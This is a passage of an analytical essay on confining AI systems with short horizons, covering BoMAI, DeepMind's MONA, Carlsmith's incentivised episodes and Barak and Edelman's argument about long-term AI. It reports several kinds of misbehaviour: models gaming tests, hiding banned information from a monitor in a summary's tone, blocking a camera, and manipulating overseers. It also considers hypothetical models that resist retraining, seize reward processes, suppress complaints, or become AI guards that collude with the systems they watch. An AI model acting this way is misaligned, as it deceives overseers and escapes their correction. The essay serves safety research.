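*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models power without discounting. Its agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. The agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes from the first point. If one option widens that range in every direction, an agent with random goals will almost certainly take it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict which option such an agent is more likely to choose. The choice can depend on whether the agent finds most outcomes acceptable and wants to avoid the few bad ones, or finds most poor and wants a better chance of the few good ones.

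The prediction that an AI will seek power is most useful when near-absolute power is within reach, because taking it would then serve almost any goal. In Tarsney's framework, a deadline can help only by ending the decision tree before the AI could gain such power.

### A sealed room

A deadline leaves the agent free to influence anything that could affect its reward before time runs out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a deadline with a sealed room to restrict that influence. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in the room and prints text on a screen. An operator in the room types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI tries to maximise its total reward for the current *episode*, the stretch of activity over which rewards add up. Pressing the button to open the room's only door ends the episode before the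 door moves, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

| Route from the agent's text to a reward | What the design does to it |
|---|---|
| Through the operator in the room to this episode's reward | Leaves it open, since this is how the agent earns its reward |
| Through the outside world to this episode's reward | Cuts it, because nothing leaves the room until the episode is over |
| Through the outside world to a later episode's reward | Leaves it open, but gives later rewards no weight |
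| Through the outside world to the stored record of this episode's reward | Leaves it open if someone could tamper with the computer afterwards |

The last route worried Cohen and colleagues. An agent might suspect that its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, which would give it a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience can't show that this suspicion is wrong.

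Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to run during an episode. Each extra cell of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β below 1. If β is a half, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens should need less memory than one that follows outside events as they happen. On that assumption, they prove that if β is small enough, the agent will almost certainly settle on models in which nothing outside the room can affect its current reward.

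The proof doesn't establish when the agent will settle. For the period before then, there is an informal argument that the agent will soon learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to plan there. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. It comes from a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments.

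The operator remains in the agent's footprint, and the agent is rewarded for convincing the operator rather than for being right. It could threaten to cause harm outside if the operator withholds reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent could not carry out this threat alone, since it can only act outside through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. They also acknowledge that nobody could run the agent, because it has to simulate many versions of the whole world.

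### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a more practical design called *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They start from *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, each useless without the others. An overseer may not recognise such a plan, so penalising bad behaviour doesn't reliably prevent it.

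Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the rewards that follow it for the rest of the episode, while MONA uses only the reward for that step. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, which keeps the system from acting aimlessly. The system can learn multi-step plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer. Using Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has an incentive to control its current state and rewards but not later ones, though it can still gain by manipulating the overseer.

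The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary training in three settings. In two of them, a language model took two steps per episode and received the same rewards under both methods.

- **Writing tests.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, and another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all have the same answer. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less reward and wrote better programs.
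- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. With MONA, the swap made no difference, and the model scored about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality.
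- **Blocks and a camera.** A simple program pushed blocks into a hole, earning 1 point per block and losing 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. The designers wanted one block, but a program that first blocked the camera could score with two, which pays if the trick takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Programs with longer optimisation horizons found it, and a MONA program did not.

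In the third setting, Farquhar and colleagues also made the approval less accurate by adding noise. The program then needed a longer horizon to do the job. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the job but too short for the trick, though a designer would have to find them.

In another experiment with the loans, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, in place of an overseer's judgement. The hack came back even though the model's own horizon was still a single step, because the model learned to slant its summaries in ways that swayed the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval has to reflect whether a step looks good to the overseer, not how it turned out. Judging each step by carrying out the whole task in the real world and scoring the result would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement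 learning.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take one step, such as a program that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers. Designers therefore have to make each step too small for the system to do unacceptable harm in it, which might be very restrictive for a very capable system. The method also rules out good plans that the overseer can't follow. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer check. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. Their experiments used small tasks and a model that is now old.

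### The episode that training rewards

Both designs depend on the designers knowing where the system's horizon ends. Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the period the designers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to the end of June, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no later consequence could have influenced the training. It could be much shorter than that, or longer than the designers think.

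In some of Krueger and colleagues' experiments, agents with a discount factor of 0 learned to give up immediate reward to benefit their later selves, so their effective horizon was longer than the discount factor implied.

Carlsmith notes that developers train language models to predict the next token, but this training also rewards internal work that helps predict later tokens, so a model can plan beyond the next one. He thinks selection between whole agents, as in population-based training, may have much less influence than the direct effect of training. He recommends studying each training process in detail and running experiments, because calling a unit of training an "episode" does not guarantee that training rewards only what happens within it.

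### Goals that outlast the episode

Even a correctly measured episode limits only what training rewards, and a model might learn a goal that extends further. If developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, "get coins in the next ten minutes" and "get coins for ever" may earn the same reward. One reason to expect the second, according to Carlsmith, is that goals don't naturally come with time limits. Someone who wants to solve a maths problem doesn't usually stop caring when the exam ends. A model may also measure time in steps or words instead of minutes, so a limit of 100 clicks could last a second or a week once the model is working in the real world.

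Training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces short-term reward. A model given five minutes to work on a maths problem will score badly if it spends them writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem this century. Developers can look for such goals by offering the model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and training it to refuse. Carlsmith warns that this works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins for ever might refuse the offer to keep training from changing its goal.

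Episode length probably makes some difference too. Carlsmith suspects that models trained on month-long episodes are more likely to develop goals that extend past the episode, partly because they get more practice at thinking about distant consequences. He admits that part of this is an intuition he can't justify.

### Wide influence before the deadline

Carlsmith notes that a model that cares only about reward within a month-long episode would have reason to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would pay off within the month. Although its goal ends with the episode, its footprint includes whoever controls the rewards. In fast-moving systems such as financial markets, a much shorter deadline might still leave enough time to influence many things.

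Shortening the deadline further confines the system more, but if the deadline is too short, the system cannot do useful work. The alternative is to remove the routes through the outside world, as BoMAI's sealed room does. A MONA system has a horizon of one step, but it is not sealed off from the world during that step, which is why the size of the step matters so much.

### Many short steps

A series of short-sighted choices can produce a long-run policy that nobody chose. Such a policy can be useful, as in Carlsmith's example of an AI that helps someone make a billion dollars by repeatedly proposing a good next step. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such an AI as a succession of separate agents, each working for its own immediate reward.

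The same process can do harm when the person approving the steps doesn't notice what they add up to. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review by researchers at Google, that developers train chatbots largely on whether people like individual replies, and so miss effects that build up over months. A reply that writes someone's essay or takes their side in a quarrel may please them today, but over time they may lose skills or become less willing to make up with other people. In a year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise.

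Denton and colleagues don't blame training alone, and some of the long-run effects they report are good. For example, AI companions improved the well-being of some people who already had moderate social networks. But their argument doesn't require any system to have long-term goals. A chatbot whose only goal is a good rating for its current reply could still make its users dependent on it, provided that dependent users go on rating its replies highly. A short horizon removes the chatbot's reason to aim for dependence, but it doesn't prevent dependence from developing.

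Their remedy is to train AI with long-term well-being in mind, which seems to be the opposite of limiting its horizon. The two can be compatible if the overseer is the one who considers the long term. Someone rating replies under MONA could mark down a reply that writes a student's essay for them, because the student will learn less. The system's reward would then depend on that rating and not on how the student does in the summer exams. However, the overseer would have to foresee slow effects that researchers are only beginning to measure.

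### Overseers with long horizons

If the overseer's foresight were perfect, though, it would bring back much of what the short horizon was meant to remove. Suppose a model acts on Monday, an expert predicts on Tuesday how many coins the action will have earned by Friday, and training uses the prediction on Wednesday. If the expert is always right, the model gets the same updates as if training had waited until Friday. Carlsmith still counts the incentivised episode as ending before Friday, because the updates come from a prediction and not from the coins. But he acknowledges that training on such predictions can produce models that pursue long-term goals, even with short episodes.

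Developers may want a model to have longer-term goals. Nobody can train a model on thousands of year-long attempts to raise profit, so a company might instead reward actions that it expects to raise next year's profit. If the company's judgement is good and hard to manipulate, a model may do best by caring about next year's profit directly, like an employee who gets good reviews by doing the job well without thinking about the reviewer. Carlsmith sees a particular danger when this judgement is imperfect. The company may be able to tell that a plan will make it successful in three years, but not whether the plan will also cause a lot of harm, so training can't distinguish a model that cares about the harm from one that doesn't.

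Defenders of MONA can reply that no perfect predictor is available, and that an overseer who predicts imperfectly protects against some hacks by failing to understand them. A plan that hides nationality in the tone of a summary earns no extra approval from an overseer who doesn't see why the tone matters. This protection weakens as the overseer gets better help. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if the overseer consults a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden signal, correctly predict a high score and push up the approval, without anyone telling the overseer why.

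### What does the confining

BoMAI needs both its sealed room, which confines it during an episode, and its deadline, which confines it afterwards. If it kept the deadline but had an internet connection, it could try to influence anyone able to put pressure on the operator before the episode ended. If it kept the sealed room but cared about later episodes, it would have a reason to send the operator out with instructions, because the operator comes back and what happens outside can affect the next reward.

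The MONA experiments tested what happens when either part of the method is removed. When the rewards stayed the same but the horizon was longer, the models hacked their rewards. The loan model also did so when the horizon was one step but approval was based on results. The short horizon prevents a system from learning plans of its own that are rewarded only later, and the overseer decides which other plans it learns.

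MONA does not limit those plans to one domain, however. If a petrol station owner used a MONA system and approved of a letter to the council about the bypass, the system could learn to write such letters, which would affect planning decisions years ahead. It would have no reason to lobby the council in a way that the owner didn't understand. Its influence could extend as far as the owner's ambitions, and the owner's horizon is fifteen years.

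## Demand for AI agents with long horizons

An owner who plans fifteen years ahead can approve an AI system's work one step at a time, so the system doesn't need fifteen-year goals of its own. If most AI customers work this way, developers have less reason to build long-horizon systems. In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that most of AI's power would come from systems with short-term goals, and that people could use such systems to compete with an AI that made long-term plans.

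### The case from 2022

Barak and Edelman classify work by when people can judge its quality. People can judge a program, an artwork or a scientific paper on its own merits as soon as it is finished. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its design before it is built. Nobody can confidently assess a strategy for a company or a country until it has been carried out.

The essay calls a goal long-term if it requires planning over large scales of time, complexity and number of agents. That definition already covers both length and breadth, so the essay is not evidence that one produces the other. Choosing shares today for the best return next week counts as a short-term goal, although next week's prices depend on thousands of companies and investors.

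The essay is about the fear that AI systems with their own aims could overpower humanity. Barak and Edelman think this would require two hypotheses to be true:

1. A powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
2. In several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They accept the first for the sake of argument. The second matters because a hostile long-term AI would face people whom short-term AI had made much stronger than people are today.

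Barak and Edelman doubt the second hypothesis mainly because of chaos. As with the weather, even the most sophisticated forecast eventually does no better than a rule of thumb. Extra skill therefore helps most in a middle range, where questions are neither easy nor hopeless. They expect AI to outperform people by a wide margin in that range and by much less beyond it.

Training is another obstacle. If a system earns its reward only at the end of a task, the small risk of a dead end at each step adds up, so in long tasks it seldom reaches a reward to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which a company can't do.

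Barak and Edelman also doubt that short-term training would produce long-term goals by accident. A model that predicts the next word could in principle improve its average score by writing "blah" forever, since after ten blahs the eleventh is easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training show that whether short-term training avoids long-term goals depends on the details of the training.

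### An AI adviser and an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways of running a company with AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can follow the reasoning, decide, and then track market share. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy with no short explanation, much as a chess program might give up its queen after finding an answer to every reply. The strategy would work only if the company kept following it, so the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think boards are unlikely to do so, and that the world is too unpredictable for such elaborate plans to be worth much.

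They claim that, as with the weather, distant causes may matter to a company but neither people nor AI can use them. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the essay, objected that resources and technology are unlike the weather because they have kept growing for a long time without settling into a stable pattern. Barak replied that fairly simple rules best capture the predictable part of the future and that the rest is noise. Kosoy answered, on the forum page *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, that the state a fast process settles into helps to steer slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow processes and work back to the fast ones.

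The spread of electric cars fits both of their views. A petrol station owner can plan around it for years, as Kosoy would expect, but foreseeing it doesn't take a superior mind. The two disagree about how many slow processes people have so far failed to notice or use. Chaos can't settle that, because it limits every planner but doesn't show that people are already close to the limit.

### Swedish test scores

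Barak and Edelman support their claim with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, as reported by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
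| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. Companies might be choosing leaders badly, but Barak and Edelman doubt that they would keep doing so at these salaries.

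The scores show that companies don't choose leaders mainly for what the test measures, but it could still be useful to a leader. Suppose success depends equally on sixteen unrelated qualities, one of which is the test score, and companies pick the best person in every thousand. The people they pick will average only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, almost exactly the figure for large companies, even though a higher score helps every one of them. Edelman also cited a study of the same Swedish data that found that test scores rise linearly with the logarithm of both company assets and chief executives' pay, though the relationship is not very large. In an answer on the page *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman accepted that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

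The comparison is also weak evidence about horizons. Universities admit medical students largely on exam results, which boards don't use to choose chief executives, and a chief executive's job differs from a doctor's in how many people it affects as well as in how far ahead it requires planning. Human scores also can't show what a system far above the human range would gain.

### Three replies

Several readers accepted that short, well-defined work would suit AI best but still thought the conclusion too hopeful. One commenter doubted that people could rely on preventing or deterring bad behaviour by AI. If AI is better than people at every short task, people will need it to guard against other AI, and guards with the same faults may join the systems they are supposed to restrain. Edelman replied that coordination and the threat of retaliation, which restrain people, could also restrain an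 AI that is not much more capable than its human-run opponents. But if the guards join the AI they are meant to restrain, that condition may no longer hold.

The same commenter thought that judging work only step by step might reduce performance too much. A business could judge an AI's code by reading it and the AI's explanation, or run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Running it is usually a better test, especially once the code is too good for the reviewer to assess. But a system that is rewarded based on first-hour reports can gain by suppressing complaints. If the business discovers this a month later and trains against it, the system may learn to stop, or to suppress complaints in ways that nobody will discover within a month.

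Selection between systems could have the same effect, even if the business doesn't want long horizons. Suppose 95 of 100 versions care only about the first hour, while 5 care about the distant future and behave well as long as anyone could catch and correct them. If the business discards 30% of the remaining short-sighted versions for tampering every month, fewer than three of them will be left after ten months, along with all five of the others.

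Edelman mainly objected that businesses would have to ignore a problem they had been warned about. Companies already take expensive precautions against dishonest employees and careless accounting, because these hurt the company itself. The commenter agreed that businesses would adopt an easy technical fix if one existed. If none did, the commenter expected businesses willing to train away the visible symptoms to gain an advantage, and made a "wild" guess of a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem with 2022's methods. The main point of disagreement is whether the harm falls on the company or, as with pollution, on everyone else.

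Competition could also lengthen horizons directly. Another reader pointed out that if the horizon that currently works keeps growing, developers who build for it will build longer-horizon systems every year and still be able to call them short-term. Even an advantage equivalent to 50% more computing power might be enough for almost everyone to choose long-horizon systems. Barak answered that this depends on how performance changes with the horizon. If the gains from longer horizons shrink quickly while the cost of training rises, the most economical horizon could stay short for a long time.

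### What people have wanted from agents since

In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and similar settings. Since then, the tasks that AI completes have grown to 27 hours of skilled work, by METR's measurement. But these tasks have checkable results, so the essay counts them as short-term however many hours they take. To test its prediction, we need to separate three things that people might want from a "long-horizon" agent.

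| What the buyer wants | Example | When the buyer can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Long unattended work on a bounded product | Rewriting a program overnight | When the tests finish |
| Continuing service with short feedback | Sorting a firm's email all year | The same day, message by message |
| Discretion over outcomes years away | Choosing where a chain of petrol stations should invest | Years later |

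The evidence is strongest for long unattended work. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public API. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They then shortened as the number of users doubled, and the newsletter Latent Space reports that they recovered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Jellyfish Research, part of a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, also found in *AI Agent Autonomy* that most sessions are short but the top 0.1% of agents run for more than an hour.

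Both companies sell to the people they studied. Their figures come from a fast-moving product, so current runs are probably longer. The growth was also confined to ambitious users, since the length of nearly every run below the 99th percentile barely changed. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The goal in all this work can stay as narrow as the program and its tests.

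There is moderate evidence of demand for agents that provide a continuing service. Anthropic had its model Claude rate groups of similar agent actions for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy, automatic meeting reminders 7.6 and watching email for urgent messages 7.5, and none scored above 1.7 for risk. In early 2026, though, no field outside software accounted for more than a few percent of the actions. OpenAI and Meta now offer personal agents that act through their users' accounts, which could make this kind of service much more common.

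Such an agent might run for years without needing a goal that extends past the next message. Its footprint includes whoever writes to the user and whatever they write about, so it may be wide, but only because the errands are varied. A service can still have slow effects, as Denton and colleagues argue about chatbots, whether or not the agent aims at them.

There is little evidence of demand for agents with discretion over distant outcomes. Trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous actions Anthropic found, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and traders can see their results quickly. The method would also miss this kind of demand, because it examined actions one at a time and couldn't reassemble them into longer sequences. An agent with ten years to run an investment fund would appear as thousands of small purchases and sales. CEO-Bench and Anthropic's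 month-long office shop show that researchers want to know whether AI can run a business, but not that owners want to hand one over.

Executive pay, however, gives an indirect reason to expect demand. Swedish companies with at least 250 employees paid their chief executives three times what doctors earned, so owners evidently value what chief executives do. If an AI did that work well for a small fraction of the price, some owners would be tempted to use it. Only this kind of work plainly calls for a wide causal footprint, because its results depend on rivals, regulators, customers' habits and technology, and a good manager tries to influence several of these.

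Developers also want models to consider distant outcomes in a more limited way. For example, a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years. This concern has a long horizon, but it requires only a refusal and gives the model no reason to influence anything.

### Keeping the long goal in human hands

Instead of handing over discretion, a person can keep the long-term goal and give AI the pieces, but this takes longer. Suppose a project has 40 pieces, each of which depends on the one before. An agent takes ten minutes per piece, and a person takes two hours to get round to checking each one. The project takes about 87 hours, and the agent works for less than seven of them. Making the agent twice as fast saves only about three hours. Checking after every tenth piece cuts the total to about 15 hours, but a mistake in the first piece can then spoil the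 next nine before anyone sees it.

Better agents don't reduce the time people spend supervising them in proportion to their ability. METR warns that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. If ten six-minute corrections become five twelve-minute ones, the person saves no time. Some work also needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, far above the 50% used for METR's headline figure. For these reasons, people keep checking even short pieces of work. Epoch AI asked why billions of people were still writing their own emails when the best systems could do about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's tests. It thought this was partly because people underused AI, but mainly because of what the systems couldn't yet do.

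People seem to give AI agents more autonomy as they gain experience using them. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they had moved from approving everything to watching for problems. But across Anthropic's public interface, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

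Agents can save users time by asking questions at the right moments. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user then spends time on these decisions rather than on the routine steps between them. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be choosing the right moments, and an agent can only ask about the decisions it notices.

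The loss in quality is harder to measure. If a petrol station owner asks for good weekly prices, staff rotas and supply contracts, AI may provide all three while nobody considers whether to install chargers. The owner can also ask for a long-term plan, but then has to be able to judge it. Sam Marks, another commenter, described a system that learns to write such plans by imitating human ones, with labels showing how good each plan was. Its goal ends when the plan is written, so it has no reason to scheme for power later. Edelman thought it was closer to a long-term agent, because long-term results determine whether a plan succeeds. Marks worried instead that by following good plans, such a system might gain a great deal of power without seeking it, and then be able to take a harmful short cut to its immediate goal.

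Researchers could test how much quality people give up by dividing the work this way. One reader of the essay proposed choosing a task with a long horizon and trying to solve it using only systems trained over a shorter one. The simulated company in CEO-Bench would be a convenient place to start. A person could run it for 500 days with AI advisers trained on week-long problems, and an agent trained on the full 500 days could run it separately. The difference in cash at the end would estimate how much the owner loses by keeping the long-term decisions.
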